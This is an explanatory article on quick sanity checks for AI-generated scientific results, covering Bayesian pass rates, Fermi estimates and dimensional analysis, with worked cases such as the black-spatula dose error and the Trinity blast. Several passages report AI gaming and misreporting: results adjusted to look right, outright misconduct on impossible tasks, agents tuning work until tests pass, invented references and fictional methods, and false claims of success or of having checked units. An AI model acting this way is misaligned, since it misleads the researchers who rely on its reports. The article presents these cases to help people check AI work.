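# Sanity-checking skills for judging scientific results produced by AI

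## What a sanity check is and what it can tell

A sanity check is a quick test that a wrong result would probably fail, and that a person can do without redoing the work behind the result. A chemist who reads that a reaction gave 130% of the maximum possible yield can tell within seconds that something went wrong, perhaps a damp product or a misread balance. A physicist who sees a probability of 1.4 can tell just as quickly that it is wrong. Neither check shows where the error lies.

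Scientists have always relied on such tests because nobody has time to redo everything they read. The tests matter more now that AI systems do much of the work. An AI agent is a large language model (LLM, the kind of program behind chatbots) that runs code and other tools over many steps with little supervision. It can derive a formula, write a simulation, analyse a dataset or plan an experiment, and return a finished report within hours. A person may need weeks to check that report line by line. Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026) argue in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* that the effort of re-checking results, rather than the ability to generate them, now limits AI-assisted research. If they are right, many AI results will get only a quick check or none, so it is useful to know how much a quick check can reveal.

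### Verification, replication and peer review

Full verification means establishing that every step of a result holds. Mathematics comes closest, because mathematicians can write a proof in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean 4, a program that accepts the proof only if its conclusion follows from its assumptions. Medvedev and colleagues applied this method to everyday scientific reasoning. They gave two AI agents four problems, including estimating the fish population of a lake and predicting how long a cup of coffee takes to cool from 90 °C to 60 °C. The agents wrote their reasoning as Lean proofs, and a person reviewed only the assumptions and the conclusions. Both agents solved all four problems. The proofs were 115 to 428 lines long, and the person had to read 16 to 97 of those lines. Even for small problems like these, the guarantee is limited. Lean can confirm that the cooling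 time follows from an assumed law of heat loss, but it can't check that law against a real cup of coffee, so a person still has to judge whether the law is reasonable.

Replication means doing the study again, with new samples or data, to see whether it gives the same result. It can expose a contaminated reagent or a fluke that reading would miss, and it often costs about as much as the original study. Rerunning an agent's code costs far less, but it isn't replication, because the same code on the same data will usually make the same mistake.

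In peer review, a journal or conference asks experts to read a manuscript and judge whether it is sound, new and important. Good reviewers use sanity checks all the time, but they work mostly from the manuscript, which seems to make flaws in research by AI systems harder to detect. Luo and colleagues (2026), whose figures appear in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026), looked for hidden failures of method in the output of two such systems. On a balanced set of cases, an audit of the manuscript alone was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. When the audit also included the working files, accuracy rose to 81.5%. Some of the failures were planted, so these percentages may not carry over to ordinary submissions. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that a reader with ten minutes should spend some of them on the files behind the paper.

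### Bounded and unbounded checks

Only some results can be checked with little work. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026), an essay on university mathematics teaching, calls a check bounded if a person can complete it locally, without reconstructing the result. One of its examples is a claimed eigenvector. An eigenvector of a matrix A is a nonzero vector v that the matrix only rescales, so that Av = λv for some number λ. Suppose an AI system reports that the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has the eigenvector (1, 1) with λ = 3. A student who could not have found this eigenvector can still confirm it by multiplying the matrix by (1, 1), which gives (2 + 1, 1 + 2) = (3, 3), or 3 times (1, 1).

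Now suppose the system reports that a colony of bacteria will grow as N(t) = N₀eᵏᵗ, where N₀ is the starting number and k the growth rate, because this solves the equation dN/dt = kN. Differentiating confirms that it does, and setting t = 0 gives back N₀. Both checks are bounded, but they don't test whether the bacteria obey the equation. A colony that is running out of food levels off, and the logistic equation describes it better. Checking the choice of equation is, in Osano's term, unbounded. Other unbounded checks include deciding whether a boundary condition was appropriate and whether a step in a proof is valid or merely plausible. Osano holds that such checks demand roughly the competence needed to produce the result, and often more, because a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid.

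As evidence on this point, Osano cites Selden and Selden (2003), who asked undergraduates to judge whether purported proofs were valid. They found that accuracy could be poor and that students might go by format and symbols instead of logic. Osano draws the practical rule that students cannot safely delegate what they cannot verify. It seems fair to apply this rule to a scientist who receives a result from outside her field, though the essay does not test that.

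The two kinds of check are harder to separate than the eigenvector example suggests. Osano also counts three other quick checks as bounded: whether a probability lies between 0 and 1, whether a limiting case (an extreme input for which the right answer is already known) comes out right, and whether a quantity has the right order of magnitude (its size to the nearest power of ten). But a probability of 0.4 passes the range test even when the true value is 0.6, and checking an order of magnitude is quick only for somebody who already knows roughly what size to expect. Many of the checks that working scientists use likewise take a minute to perform but years to learn, and a result that passes can still be wrong.

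### What a pass is worth

Suppose a scientist receives 1,000 results from an AI system, and 30% of them are wrong. Her check catches 60% of the wrong results and mistakenly flags 5% of the right ones.

- Of the 300 wrong results, the check flags 180 and lets 120 through. Each of those 120 is a false pass, a wrong result that passes the check.
- Of the 700 right results, the check flags 35 by mistake and lets 665 through.

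So 785 results pass, and 120 of them, about 15%, are still wrong. The check has halved her risk, which is well worth a minute's work.

The general formula is Bayes' rule. Write w for the share of results that are wrong before the check, c for the share of wrong results that the check catches, and f for the share of right results that it flags by mistake. Then

P(wrong, given a pass) = w(1 − c) / [w(1 − c) + (1 − w)(1 − f)]

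which here gives 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.665) = 0.153. The same check means different things depending on where the results come from:

| Wrong before the check | Wrong among results that pass | Wrong among results that the check flags |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 39% |
| 30% | 15% | 84% |
| 60% | 39% | 95% |

Even after passing the check, a result from the worst source is more likely to be wrong than an unchecked result from the middle one. Most flags on results from the best source are false alarms, so a scientist who treats every flag as a reason to discard the result, rather than to examine it more closely, will mostly discard good work.

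To lower the 15% to 5% with a single check, the scientist would need one that catches about 88% of wrong results instead of 60%. A second check also helps, but how much depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first.

The number c is the weak point of the calculation, because a check's catch rate depends on the kind of error. A units check always catches a missing factor of length but never a missing factor of 2. The rate also falls when the system that produced the result could run the check itself. An agent that keeps adjusting its work until a test passes will remove the errors the test can detect, so a larger share of the errors that reach the scientist will be ones it can't. A check the agent has not already used is therefore more useful.

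The 30% is an assumption too. Measured rates for AI research systems are high, but the researchers who measured them chose difficult conditions. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) has 52 tasks built from the records of real laboratories. In each task, an agent gets the notebooks and data that a laboratory had at some point in its work, requests further experiments within a budget, and writes a report. A second agent returns readings taken or calculated from the laboratory's records, and a third scores the report against what the laboratory later found. The best of 13 models, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 45.0 out of 100, while routes from the records that an expert could follow to solve each task averaged 97.8. The scoring is strict, since a report that misses full credit on any core item gets zero, but this is arguably appropriate for a scientist who has to decide whether to believe the conclusion.

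*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) instead tested what models do when they cannot honestly complete a task. One of the files had column headings but no data. Human annotators found outright misconduct in 15.6% of 231 runs with seven models, and misconduct or sloppy or incomplete work in 34.2%. Admitting failure was the only correct answer in every scenario, so these rates are little guide to how models behave in ordinary work. Neither study provides the w that a particular scientist needs, but she can estimate it roughly by fully checking a sample of the results she receives and keeping a tally.

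### The forms in which AI results arrive

The possible checks depend on what the scientist has. A derivation is a chain of equations or arguments that ends in a formula or a theorem. All of it is on the page, so a reader can test any line. In mathematics, a computer may already have checked the derivation. Medvedev and colleagues point to OpenAI's October 2026 release of hundreds of AI-produced mathematical results, many with Lean proofs. Derivations in physics or chemistry rarely come with a comparable check, and they depend on a choice of approximations.

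With code or a simulation, the reader gets numbers and plots from a program that may be thousands of lines long. The fact that the program runs without errors is weak evidence that it is correct. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field up to June 2026, lists generated code that runs but implements the wrong algorithm as a recurring problem. But the reader can inspect the numbers and rerun the program with inputs for which she knows the answer.

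A data analysis turns a dataset into a claim about the world. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) describe an analysis that their AI system produced with an economist, which found that homeowners' insurance premiums in Florida rose by 83% between 2013 and 2023. Anybody who has paid such premiums can ask whether an increase that large is believable. The choices behind the figure, such as which records to drop and how to fill gaps, are much harder to see from the finished claim.

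A laboratory run, in which an agent plans the experiment and people or robots carry it out, leaves the reader the least to recheck. The sample may be used up, and an accurate record of the readings does not show what caused them. In one of the cases that Wan and Zhu took from an open laboratory notebook, a protein reading came from the soap in the buffer solution, not from the cells. Spotting this error takes knowledge of the method, and rerunning the analysis would not reveal it.

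Whatever its form, the result usually comes in a well-written report, but good writing is no longer a reliable sign of care. Writing twenty clean pages with consistent notation and tidy figures used to take a person weeks, and the writer probably noticed many errors along the way, so polish was a fair, if imperfect, sign of care. Kong and colleagues describe AI systems that produce papers far more quickly or cheaply. The AI Scientist produces complete papers for about $15 each, and FARS wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. Medvedev and colleagues observe that language models answer in the same confident tone whether they are right or wrong. In terms of the calculation above, good prose has become a test that right and wrong results pass equally often, so it leaves a 30% risk at 30%.

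An audit of 75 AI-written papers, published with *ScientistOne* (2026), found failures in the chain of evidence in papers from every competing system. These included invented references (up to 21%) and method sections that described fictional procedures, and evaluations that looked only at surface presentation could not detect them. The auditors were comparing rival systems with their own, so the size of the gap between them should be read with some caution. An agent's own claim of success is also unreliable. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), Trehan and Chopra tried four times to have agents take a machine-learning project from idea to paper. Three attempts failed, and one recurring fault was a tendency to declare success despite obvious failure.

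### Two supervised projects

Benchmarks give error rates but show little of what a person does when checking. Two projects from the winter and spring of 2025–26 show more of this, because in each a physicist supervised an AI agent through a complete piece of research and published an account of doing so.

Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, spent the last two weeks of December 2025 guiding Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in quantum field theory. When electrons and positrons collide, debris sprays out, and physicists describe the shape of the spray with a number called the C-parameter. The standard approximations break down at one point in its distribution, and the aim was to repair the prediction there. Schwartz gave only text prompts and did not edit the files. The work took 102 tasks, more than 110 drafts, 36 million tokens (the word fragments that a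 model reads and writes) and over 40 hours of computing. The paper came out in early January, and Schwartz (2026) states in *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* that Claude performed all the calculations, numerical analysis and manuscript preparation. He had deliberately chosen a problem that he was confident he could solve himself, in three to five months by his estimate. Anthropic published Schwartz's longer account of the process, in which he describes a draft that looked professional on 22 December but, when he read it, contained results that the model had adjusted to look right.

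Nhat-Minh Nguyen, a cosmologist at the University of Tokyo, kept a more systematic record. *Physics Is All You Need* (Nguyen, 2026) describes 12 work days in which the coding agent Claude Code wrote about 2,100 lines of software that predicts how galaxies cluster. Nguyen tested the software throughout against a reference code, an established program whose output served as the answer key. The work took 57 sessions and produced a log of 15 issues dating from April 2026, though Nguyen grants that a stricter count could give 13. The log does not record who proposed each fix, so Nguyen relied on memory for this, cross-checked against the agent's review of its own session logs. One issue was a tuned number that passed every automated test but corresponded to nothing in the theory.

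## Estimating the order of magnitude

Calculation errors are often large. A misplaced decimal point or a forgotten conversion can change a result tenfold or a thousandfold. A Fermi estimate, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, is one way to work out roughly how large the answer should be. The estimator splits the quantity into factors that are easier to guess, multiplies the guesses and compares the product with the reported value.

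### Splitting a quantity into factors

Suppose an AI agent that planned and analysed a laboratory run reports that one litre of bacterial culture gave 300 milligrams of a purified protein. A biochemist can estimate the yield from four factors:

- A litre of dense culture holds about 3 × 10¹² cells.
- Each cell contains about 2 × 10⁻¹³ grams of protein.
- The protein she wants might make up a tenth of that.
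- Purification might recover half of it.

The first two factors give 0.6 grams of total protein. A tenth of this is 60 milligrams, and half of that is 30 milligrams, so the reported yield is ten times her estimate.

The report could still be right, because some cultures grow much denser and some strains make far more of a chosen protein. But she has reason to ask how dense the culture became and how the agent measured the yield. The first two factors also set an upper limit, since nobody can purify more protein than the cells contain. A report of 3 grams would need a culture at least five times as dense as she assumed. This limit is more reliable than her estimate because it depends on fewer guesses.

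When a factor is hard to guess, it helps to pick a value that is surely too small and one that is surely too large, multiply them and take the square root. If the wanted protein must make up between 1% and 50% of the total, this gives about 7%. The ordinary average, about 25%, is about half the upper value but 25 times the lower one. The biochemist should write down her estimate before she looks at the reported yield, because seeing it first tends to pull her guess towards it.

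### How the errors combine

Each of the four guesses might be off by a factor of 2. If all four were too high, the product would be 2⁴ = 16 times too high, but usually some guesses are too high and others too low, and they partly cancel. Because these errors multiply, it is easier to work with their logarithms, which add. For independent errors the typical size of the sum grows with the square root of the number of terms. So if there are n factors and each is uncertain by a factor of u, the product is uncertain by a factor of

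u^√n

which for four factors uncertain by 2 is 2² = 4. "Uncertain by a factor of 2" means here that the true value lies within a factor of 2 of the guess about two times in three. The biochemist's estimate of 30 milligrams therefore stands for a range of roughly 7.5 to 120. A reported yield of 300 stands out, while a yield of 39 milligrams, 30% above her estimate, is unremarkable.

The same reasoning shows how often the check works. Suppose she flags any reported value that differs from her estimate by more than a factor of 10. A colleague knows each factor to within 1.5, so his product is uncertain by 1.5² = 2.25, and he can flag anything beyond a factor of 4 without raising more false alarms than she does. If their errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, they flag these shares of reported values:

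| Reported value | Factors known to within 2, flag beyond 10 times | Factors known to within 1.5, flag beyond 4 times |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 9% |
| 30% too high | 10% | 10% |
| 3 times too high | 20% | 36% |
| 10 times too high | 50% | 87% |
| 100 times too high | 95% | over 99% |

An order-of-magnitude estimate can't distinguish a 30% error from a correct value, even with better knowledge of the factors that go into it. That knowledge helps most with errors of about tenfold, where it raises the share caught from 50% to 87%.

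The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that no factor is missing. If two guesses come from the same mistaken source, their errors will not cancel. A missing factor is harder to notice, because nothing in the multiplication reveals it. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tests AI agents on carrying out physics research from start to finish. In one example, agents listed the sources of error in an experiment but left out Rydberg decay, in which atoms in very highly excited states fall to lower ones. According to the paper, a specialist in atomic physics would naturally have considered it.

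### The black plastic utensils

Sometimes a paper gives the factors in a calculation, so the reader doesn't have to guess them. *From e-waste to living space* (Liu, Brandsma and Schreder, *Chemosphere*, October 2024) examined whether recycling had carried flame retardants from the plastic in televisions and other electronics into black plastic toys and kitchenware. The study found flame retardants in many of the items tested, and estimated that a person cooking with a contaminated utensil would take in 34,700 nanograms a day of the flame retardant BDE-209.

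The paper compared the estimated intake of BDE-209 with the US Environmental Protection Agency's reference dose, a daily intake that is unlikely to cause harm. The reference dose is 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. The paper gave the limit for a 60 kg adult as 42,000 nanograms a day, so the estimated intake came to 83% of the limit, and the paper described it as an amount that "would approach" the reference dose. Newspapers advised readers to throw out their black spatulas.

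The printed limit was 42,000, but 60 × 7,000 is 420,000. The estimated intake is 8.3% of the correct limit. A reader could have caught the error by counting zeros, or by dividing the printed limit by the dose per kilogram. The result is 42,000 / 7,000 = 6, so the printed limit was right for a person who weighs 6 kg, such as a baby a few months old.

Joe Schwarcz, a chemist at McGill University, pointed out the mistake in a newspaper column that the university republished as *Are Black Plastic Spatulas and Serving Spoons Safe to Use?*. Others noticed it too, according to WHYY's *How does electronic waste end up in black plastic kitchen utensils?*. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *How a simple math error sparked a panic* (2024), suggests that the authors missed it because the wrong number fit their argument, and people tend to re-check results that don't. The unit probably also made the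 mistake harder to notice. Schwarcz remarked that micrograms would have been more usual, and in micrograms the comparison is between 34.7 and either 42 or 420, which is easier to take in.

Megan Liu, the lead author, called the mistake a typo and told the *National Post* that it did not affect the results or the group's recommendations. *Corrigendum to 'From e-waste to living space'* (2024) replaces 42,000 with 420,000, describes the intake as an order of magnitude below the reference dose, and says that the overall conclusion stands. That is fair for the finding that recycled plastic carries flame retardants into kitchenware, which doesn't depend on the limit, but it is less convincing for the advice. Gelman asks what the group would have done if the mistake had gone the other way, so that a printed 8% was really 80%. He assumes that they would have called the tenfold difference a big deal,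 and he argues that how urgently to act depends on the size of the risk.

The intake figure was wrong too. In a second corrigendum, dated September 2025, Liu and colleagues explained that they had misread the formula for how much flame retardant passes from a utensil into hot cooking oil. The corrected calculation has three factors:

0.27 × 250,000 × 0.117 ≈ 7,900 nanograms a day

The median concentration is 250,000 nanograms per gram of plastic, 0.117 is the share that passes into the oil, and 0.27 has to be grams of plastic a day for the units to balance. The result is about 2% of the reference dose. The estimate is meant as a worst case, because it uses only four of the nine kitchen utensils analysed. Of the other five, three had too little BDE-209 to measure, and two were peelers, which aren't used in hot oil.

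Together the two errors made the exposure look about 44 times closer to the limit than it was. Anybody could find the first by multiplying 60 by 7,000. The second was a factor-of-4.4 error in a quantity that few people could guess to within a factor of 4, so a Fermi estimate would probably have missed it. Finding it required going back to the formula and the experiments behind it.

### AI results of the wrong size

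Nguyen reports that the AI agent in his galaxy-clustering project settled ten of the 15 logged issues by itself, rerunning its tests against the reference code until they passed. It solved two more sooner because Nguyen noticed that some values had the wrong magnitude. Tests that compared only the shapes of curves could not have caught this, because a stray constant multiplies every point on a curve equally. Such constants can come from units. Cosmologists often quote distances in units that contain h, a number of about 0.7 that represents the expansion rate of the universe, and an extra factor of h³ makes a value about a third of what it should be.

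The case is modest evidence because the project had one supervisor and the agent might have found both faults later without help. Nguyen also had a reference code for comparison, so he or she did not have to remember the right order of magnitude.

Faroughy, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Collider-Bench*, found a similar pattern in many more runs. They asked AI agents to reproduce published predictions of how many collisions at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva, would show signs of a hypothetical new particle. The expected number is roughly a product of four factors:

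N ≈ L × σ × β × Aε

L is the integrated luminosity, which measures how much collision data the experiment recorded. The cross section σ measures how often collisions produce the particle, β is the share of those particles that decay in the relevant way, and Aε is the share of events that survive the detector and the selection rules. The agents did much better on the distribution of events across the histogram than on the total number of events. Many failures came from the first three factors or from how the agents combined them. Some agents calculated σ for the wrong process or particle mass, and others calculated a rate but never applied it.

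In one task, Claude Opus 4.7 got the shape of the histogram right to within about 4%, but its error on the full yields was 11.3 times the size of the published values. Because the shape was nearly correct, this means its event counts were about 12 times too high on average, and the plot would have looked right to anyone who didn't read the vertical axis.

A physicist can check such a total with the ceiling method. All the tasks used a dataset of 35.9 inverse femtobarns. If a process has a cross section of 2 femtobarns, the collider produced about 35.9 × 2 ≈ 72 such events, and no analysis can select more than that. As a baseline, Faroughy and colleagues had a physicist supervise Opus 4.7 on the same tasks. The worst supervised result had an error of 0.33 on the measure that gave 11.3 above, and no unsupervised agent reliably did as well. The physicist checked whether results were physically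 plausible, but also chose the next steps and settled questions of convention, so we can't tell from this comparison how much checking sizes helped on its own.

*AI Cosplaying as Astrophysicists* (2026), a study of simulated research workflows, describes an agent that calculated a black hole's Eddington ratio as 560, when the right answer was about 0.5. This ratio is the light from infalling matter divided by the amount at which its pressure would balance gravity. The agent added a note that it had confirmed the formula and the units. Most astronomers would question 560 because they know that steadily feeding black holes rarely get far above 1.

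### How well models and people estimate

A scientist might ask an AI model how large an answer should be, since models can draw on far more facts than any one person. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 models on 529 Fermi questions. Depending on the model, 12% to 34% of answers were within a factor of about 3 of the truth, and 30% to 63% were off by more than a factor of 100. These were small models that anyone can download, so the percentages are a poor guide to the strongest current systems.

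Combining 30 answers from one model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%, because the model made much the same mistake each time. If its errors on each question had been random around the right answer, the error would have fallen by 74–79%. When several copies of a model debated their answers, they ended up agreeing more closely but were hardly more accurate, so agreement among them is weak evidence that an estimated size is right. Different models also tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. All 15 overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with their guesses pulled towards about a million.

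Models are also too sure of their estimates. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) asked three small commercial models for ranges that should contain the true answer 99% of the time, but the ranges contained it only about 65% of the time. One model, GPT-4o-mini, did no better when asked for 99% certainty than for 90%. Larger models may do better, but the only test of them cited here found modest results. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) found that estimates from six frontier models of the time were about as useful as five observations drawn from the real data, which helps someone with no data but adds little to fifty measurements.

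Answer keys are worth checking too. One of Epstein and colleagues' sample questions is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, and the listed answer is 10¹³. The state covers about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ square centimetres and a penny covers about 2.85, so the answer should be about 4 × 10¹⁴, about 40 times the listed value. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of the answers in their main set as possibly wrong, too few to explain the models' errors.

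Fortuna and Bertalanič cite psychological research, going back to 1910, in which people's judgements of size drifted towards the middle of the range they were shown, much as the models' guesses did. They also cite experiments in which averaging several guesses from one person helped less than averaging guesses from different people. A second guess from the same person helped more if the person started from a different premise. For the biochemist, this might mean starting again from the weight of the harvested cells instead of their number. None of this research measures how well scientists estimate quantities in their own field, which matters most for checking AI results.

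### A stock of reference quantities

In each of these examples the arithmetic is easy, and the check depends on knowing a few numbers. The biochemist could not have started without a rough figure for the protein in a cell, and the astronomer needs to know what a normal Eddington ratio looks like. Most fields have perhaps a few dozen such quantities that come up again and again:

| Field | Reference quantity | A result it would expose |
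|---|---|---|
| Physiology | A resting adult's heart pumps about 5 litres of blood a minute | A model of a resting patient that pumps 50 |
| Chemistry | A reaction that finishes within hours at room temperature has an energy barrier of about 90 kJ/mol or less | A computed barrier of 250 kJ/mol for such a reaction |
| Climate science | The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its surface | A simulation that absorbs 2,400 |

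Scientists can look up such values, and a handbook is a better source than the AI system under review, which may repeat its own mistake. But people usually look up a value only after something seems odd. They recognize 560 or 42,000 as odd by comparing it with a quantity they remember, and most scientists remember few such quantities outside their own field.

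## Dimensions and units

Unlike a Fermi estimate, a dimensional check doesn't require a scientist to remember any numbers, so she can use it on a formula from outside her field as long as she knows what each symbol stands for.

A dimension is a kind of quantity, such as length, time, mass or a combination of these. A unit is an agreed amount of that quantity. Metres, miles and light-years are all units of length. Physicists write M, L and T for mass, length and time, so speed has the dimension L/T. Energy has the dimension of mass times speed squared, or ML²/T².

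Both sides of an equation must have the same dimension, a rule that physicists call dimensional homogeneity. If one side were a length and the other a time, switching from metres to feet would change the number on only one side, and the equation could not hold in both units. Terms that a formula adds together must also have the same dimension. The input of an exponential, a logarithm or a sine must be a pure number. In the growth formula N₀eᵏᵗ, for example, k is a rate per hour and t a number of hours, so the hours cancel.

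Suppose an AI system derives the distance that a car needs to stop and reports v/(2μg), where v is the car's speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and μ the friction coefficient, a pure number. Speed has dimensions L/T and acceleration has dimensions L/T², so the formula gives a time instead of a distance and must be wrong. The correct formula is v²/(2μg).

### The pi theorem

Dimensions can also show what form an unknown formula must take. The Buckingham pi theorem covers any physical relation between n quantities whose dimensions are combinations of k independent ones. Anybody can rewrite such a relation in terms of

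p = n − k

dimensionless groups, which are products of powers of the quantities in which all the dimensions cancel.

The braking problem has four quantities (distance d, v, g and μ) and two dimensions (L and T), so there are two dimensionless groups. They can be dg/v² and μ, so dg/v² depends only on μ. Finding that it equals 1/(2μ) takes physics, but the theorem does rule out some answers. For example, the braking distance can't depend on the car's mass, because no other quantity contains M to cancel it.

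### The energy of the Trinity explosion

The first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test, took place in New Mexico in July 1945. Two years later the US government declassified photographs of the fireball, marked with times and a length scale. To estimate the energy E from them, assume that it depends only on the radius R of the blast wave, the time t since the explosion and the density ρ of the surrounding air. Four quantities and three dimensions leave one group, which must be a constant, K. The formula is therefore E = K ρᵃRᵇtᶜ, and the dimensions determine the exponents:

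- Energy contains M once, and only the density contains M, so a = 1.
- Energy contains T⁻², and only the time contains T, so c = −2.
- Energy contains L². The density contributes L⁻³, so the radius must contribute L⁵, and b = 5.

This gives E = K ρR⁵/t². Classroom versions often take K as 1 and the radius as 140 metres after 0.025 seconds. With air at 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, the energy is

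1.2 × 140⁵ / 0.025² ≈ 10¹⁴ joules

or about 25 kilotons of TNT. Selby, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later*, put the yield at 24.8 ± 2 kilotons after analysing 13 pieces of trinitite, the glass that the explosion left behind.

Such close agreement is partly luck. Geoffrey Taylor measured the radius at 0.025 seconds as 130 metres, not 140, in *The formation of a blast wave by a very intense explosion* (1950). Because the formula contains the fifth power of the radius, this small change lowers the estimate to 17 kilotons. The true yield is also uncertain. The earlier official value was 21 kilotons, and *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device* (Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon, 2026) reported only 9.1 ± 4.5 kilotons from four trinitite samples, roughly what the plutonium core alone would have released.

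Taking K as 1 was lucky too. Taylor had to solve the equations of gas flow to find K, which depends on how air behaves at extreme temperatures. He summarised that behaviour in a number, γ. For γ = 1.4, the value for ordinary air, K is 0.856 and the yield is 16.8 kilotons. As γ rises from 1.2 to 1.667, K falls from 1.727 to 0.487 and the yield from 34 kilotons to 9.5. According to a popular story, Taylor worked out the energy by dimensional analysis alone, but both Díaz (2020), in *Explosion analysis from images*, and Mone and Seshadri (2024), in *Revisiting Taylor and the Trinity Test*, reject it.

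### Testing a simulated blast

Suppose an AI agent writes a blast simulation, sets the energy to 10¹⁴ joules and reports a radius of 300 metres after 0.025 seconds. From these values and the air density ρ, a reader can calculate that the group ρR⁵/(Et²) is about 47, when it should be close to 1. A blast would need about 40 times as much energy to grow that large in that time, so the simulation is wrong or the agent has mislabelled the time or the radius.

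The reader should calculate the energy from the radius, not just check whether the radius looks plausible. A kiloton of TNT is 10¹² calories, or 4.18 × 10¹² joules. If the agent forgot the conversion and used 10¹² joules per kiloton, the simulated bomb would have less than a quarter of the intended energy, but the radius would be only 25% too small, because it varies with the fifth root of the energy. Few people would notice a radius of 105 metres instead of 140, but that radius implies an energy of about 6 kilotons instead of the intended 25, which is an obvious error.

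A single radius can't confirm that the formula applies, as Díaz points out about the photographs, but several radii can, even if the reader doesn't know K. The radius should grow as t^(2/5), so it should quadruple when the time increases 32-fold. In Taylor's table the radius is 34.2 metres at 0.8 milliseconds and 130 metres at 25 milliseconds. The radius grew 3.8-fold while the time increased 31-fold, close to the predicted 4.0. If a simulated radius grew eightfold over the same interval, either the code would be wrong or the simulation would include something the formula leaves out.

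### Errors that still balance

Four kinds of error leave the dimensions intact:

- **A wrong pure number.** The braking distance v²/(μg) is twice as long as it should be, and it is still a length.
- **A wrong sign.** A cup of coffee cools at a rate proportional to the difference between its temperature and the room's. If a derivation loses the minus sign, the coffee gets hotter and hotter, in perfectly good degrees per minute.
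- **A mix-up between quantities of the same dimension.** An agent that uses the fireball's diameter as its radius makes the energy 2⁵ = 32 times too large.
- **A wrong function of a dimensionless ratio.** A formula can contain any function of such a ratio, or omit the ratio altogether, without upsetting the balance.

The Trinity formula can go wrong in the last of these ways because it leaves out the pressure p₀ of the surrounding air. Mone and Seshadri start from a fuller list of seven quantities, including the pressure and density inside and outside the blast wave, which gives four dimensionless groups instead of one. One possible group is p₀R³/E, which compares the energy needed to push the surrounding air aside with the energy of the bomb. At 140 metres it is about 0.003, so ignoring the outside pressure causes little error. At one kilometre it is about 1, and the formula gives a blast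 front moving at about 115 metres per second. That is a third of the speed of sound, and a shock wave can't travel slower than sound. An AI system that applied the formula at one kilometre would get a wrong answer that passes every check of dimensions.

An agent's statement that its units balance is weak evidence that the result is right. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 runs in which AI agents submitted incorrect engineering code after it had passed their own checks. In 70.3% of them, the agents relied on generic consistency checks. That figure is not specific to unit checks, but unit checks are also generic, because they don't test whether a formula is the right one for the problem.

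### Constants set to 1

Theoretical physicists often choose units in which the speed of light c equals 1, so that c drops out and their equations are shorter. But length and time then have the same dimension, so a reader can no longer use units to tell them apart. Each additional constant set to 1, usually ħ (the constant of quantum mechanics) or G (the constant of gravity), removes another dimension.

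| Constants set to 1 | Dimensions left | A wrong formula that now passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mass, length, time | None with unbalanced dimensions |
| c | Mass, length | An energy of mc instead of mc² |
| c and ħ | Mass | A length of ħ²/(mc) instead of ħ/(mc) |
| c, ħ and G | None | A black-hole radius of 2M² instead of 2M |

When a formula is written in units where c and G equal 1, the reader can try to put the constants back. If an AI system gives the radius of a black hole as 2M², no combination of c and G will turn the right-hand side into a length, so the formula is wrong. Once ħ equals 1 as well, some combination always works, so the test is useless. The agent can also make a mistake at the end of a calculation, when it converts back to ordinary units to get a number. If it misses a factor of c, the answer in metres and seconds will be wrong by a factor of about 300 million, which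 a check of its size would catch even if the formula looked fine.

In biology and other fields that fit formulas to data, constants can make a formula's units balance even when the formula is wrong. A common rule gives an animal's resting energy use as 70 × m^0.75 kilocalories a day, where m is its mass in kilograms. The 70 carries whatever units make the equation balance, so checking the dimensions can't show whether the exponent is right. The rule also fails without warning if somebody enters the mass in grams, giving about 300,000 kilocalories a day for a 70-kilogram person instead of 1,700.

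### Units in code

Most programs store a length as a number without its unit. Unless the programmer uses software that attaches units to numbers, one part of a program can write a length in one unit and another part can read it as kilometres. For example, astronomers often measure distances in astronomical units, each about 150 million kilometres. If a program passes the Earth's distance from the Sun, 1 astronomical unit, to a function that expects kilometres, the function will treat the distance as 1 kilometre.

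del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, asked AI agents to plan a fleet of spacecraft that would mine asteroids, a problem from an international competition. The instructions warned the agents to keep physical units consistent between software libraries. Even so, inconsistent units were one of the main reasons that their code failed, and no attempt produced a valid mission. The models, the latest of which were o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now well behind the best. The competition's own checking program also rejected the faulty missions, so nobody was likely to mistake them for good ones. A research project seldom has a checker like that.

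A check of dimensions usually misses unit errors of this kind, because a kilometre and an astronomical unit are both lengths. The two unit errors in Nguyen's cosmology software are even harder to find. Both involve h, a factor of about 0.7. Cosmologists often measure distances in megaparsecs divided by h. *Probes of the Early Universe* defines h as the ratio of the universe's expansion rate to 100 kilometres per second per megaparsec. That makes h a pure number, so a formula can gain or lose any power of h without changing its dimensions.

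The AI agent made both kinds of slip. It multiplied a group of functions by a stray h³, the factor for converting a volume between the two units. In another term it used (k/h)² instead of k², which made the term about twice as large as it should have been. Here k is the wavenumber, which measures how finely a pattern repeats in space and has the dimension 1/L. Nguyen describes this as an error in the exponent of k, but his list of issues shows that k was squared before and after the fix, and that the mistake was dividing by h.

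Comparisons of curve shapes missed these two errors, and Nguyen writes that he noticed them by magnitude. However, his table of issues lists the h³ error among those the agent fixed alone, and two separate classifications of the wavenumber error disagreed about whether he had helped.

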